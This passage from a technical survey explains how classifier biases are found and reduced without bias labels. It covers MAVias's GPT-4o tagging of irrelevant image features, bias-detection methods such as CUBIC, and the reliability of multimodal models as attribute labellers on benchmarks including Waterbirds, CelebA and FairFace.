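The training data mattered more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%, but the two sets of models also differ in design.

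ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a labeller. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet reached 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars. A small test on hand-labelled images from each group would be a better guide, though it requires some of the annotation that the method is meant to avoid.

### Having models name the bias

When the bias is unknown, a model can generate candidates. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) first uses an image-tagging model to describe each picture with words from a vocabulary of 4,585 tags. GPT-4o, a large language model, then picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the target label. For a picture of a dog on a sofa, these might include "couch", "pillow" and "red". A text encoder turns each picture's irrelevant tags into a single vector, and a small extra layer converts that vector into class scores.

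During training, MAVias adds these scores to the main model's scores, much as BAdd adds a bias predictor's features, and it drops them afterwards. On UrbanCars, predictions from the tags alone were correct for 98.4% of the urban cars whose two cues both matched their class and for none of the ten whose cues both conflicted with it, so the tags captured the bias well.

The method received no information about gender in CelebA, but "woman" and "dress" were among the most common irrelevant tags for blond hair, and "man" and "tie" were among those for other hair colours. On the truncated version of CelebA, it reached 87.1% accuracy on bias-conflicting images, 2.2 points above FLAC-B, which also needs no named bias, and 1.6 points below FLAC with a gender predictor trained on FairFace. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by 6.7 points when both cues conflicted with the class, compared with 40.1 points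 for the best earlier method without bias labels.

On Waterbirds, MAVias reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, five points above the best earlier result without bias labels. This lead is uncertain because the earlier score came from another paper, and Learning from Failure scored slightly higher than MAVias in the VB-Mitigator benchmark.

Sarridis and colleagues compared the tags GPT-4o marked as relevant with their own choices. Of GPT-4o's tags, 96% were correct on Waterbirds, 82% on CelebA and 89% on UrbanCars, but it missed between 21% and 28% of the relevant ones. A missed tag is treated as bias, so training discourages the main model from using a legitimate feature. In ImageNet-9, for example, "fur" is among the ten most common tags marked as irrelevant for the class "carnivore".

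Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied little across five language models, from 91.9% to 93.7%. The tag vocabulary mattered more, and accuracy fell to 79.4% when only a fifth of the tags were used, because the method cannot detect a bias that has no tag. Sarridis and colleagues add that cloud-based language models are poorly suited to sensitive pictures such as medical images and identity documents.

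MAVias lists every irrelevant feature before training, whether or not a classifier would use it. Other methods look for the features that a trained classifier does use:

- *Say My Name* (2024) describes a classifier's bias in keywords and gives a score for how strongly the classifier depends on it.
- *CUBIC* (2025) measures how far adding a concept to a description moves its vector across the classifier's decision boundary. It needs neither a list of suspected biases nor examples of the classifier's failures.
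- *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language model that writes hypotheses about the classifier, such as a preference for white dogs, and runs experiments to test and revise them.

These methods let a person reject an attribute wrongly suspected of being a bias, such as the colour of ripe bananas. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) removes the person from the process. A vision-language model detects the attributes in each picture, and the method measures how strongly each attribute is associated with a class. The method then uses these measurements to relabel the training data and trains on a balanced version, with no bias labels even for validation.

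### Larger multimodal models as labellers

A multimodal model that answers questions about pictures can replace CLIP as the labeller, and it may do better on attributes that CLIP labels poorly. *EquiSteer* (2026), which aims to make image generators less biased, uses labels for about 1,600 generated pictures in each test condition. The paper compares GPT-4o and CLIP with two human annotators on 600 of the pictures. On race, which had five categories, GPT-4o agreed with the first annotator on about 95% of pictures and with the second on 83% to 86%, depending on the image generator. CLIP agreed with the annotators on about 50% to 55%.

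The two annotators agreed on only about 79% of the pictures, so part of any labeller's apparent error on race comes from the categories themselves. A final classifier's measured worst-group accuracy therefore depends on whose labels define the groups. GPT-4o could also answer "uncertain". CLIP can do this only if the user adds a rule for close scores.

Average agreement can hide errors in particular groups. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests multimodal models on 1,988 FairFace portraits, with 142 for each combination of seven racial categories and two genders. Models that generate text one word at a time recognised race better than diffusion models, which refine a whole answer in steps. On tightly cropped faces, some models classified gender more accurately for women and others for men. Even models with the same image encoder and training procedure differed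 in which racial groups they confused. Since the direction of the errors depends on the model, a user cannot assume that a labeller that worked for one attribute or dataset will make the same kinds of mistake on another.

Some pictures have no correct label, such as the Waterbirds scenes with both land and water. *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a related skill on fashion photographs, where an attribute may not apply to the product shown. Over 18 attributes, GPT-5 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 61.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.0%, compared with about 21% for a classifier built on a fashion version of CLIP. On recognising that an attribute did not apply, GPT-5 scored only 37.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.1%. Both are older models, but a labeller with this weakness would confidently label pictures that should have no label, and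 those pictures would enter a predicted group at full weight.
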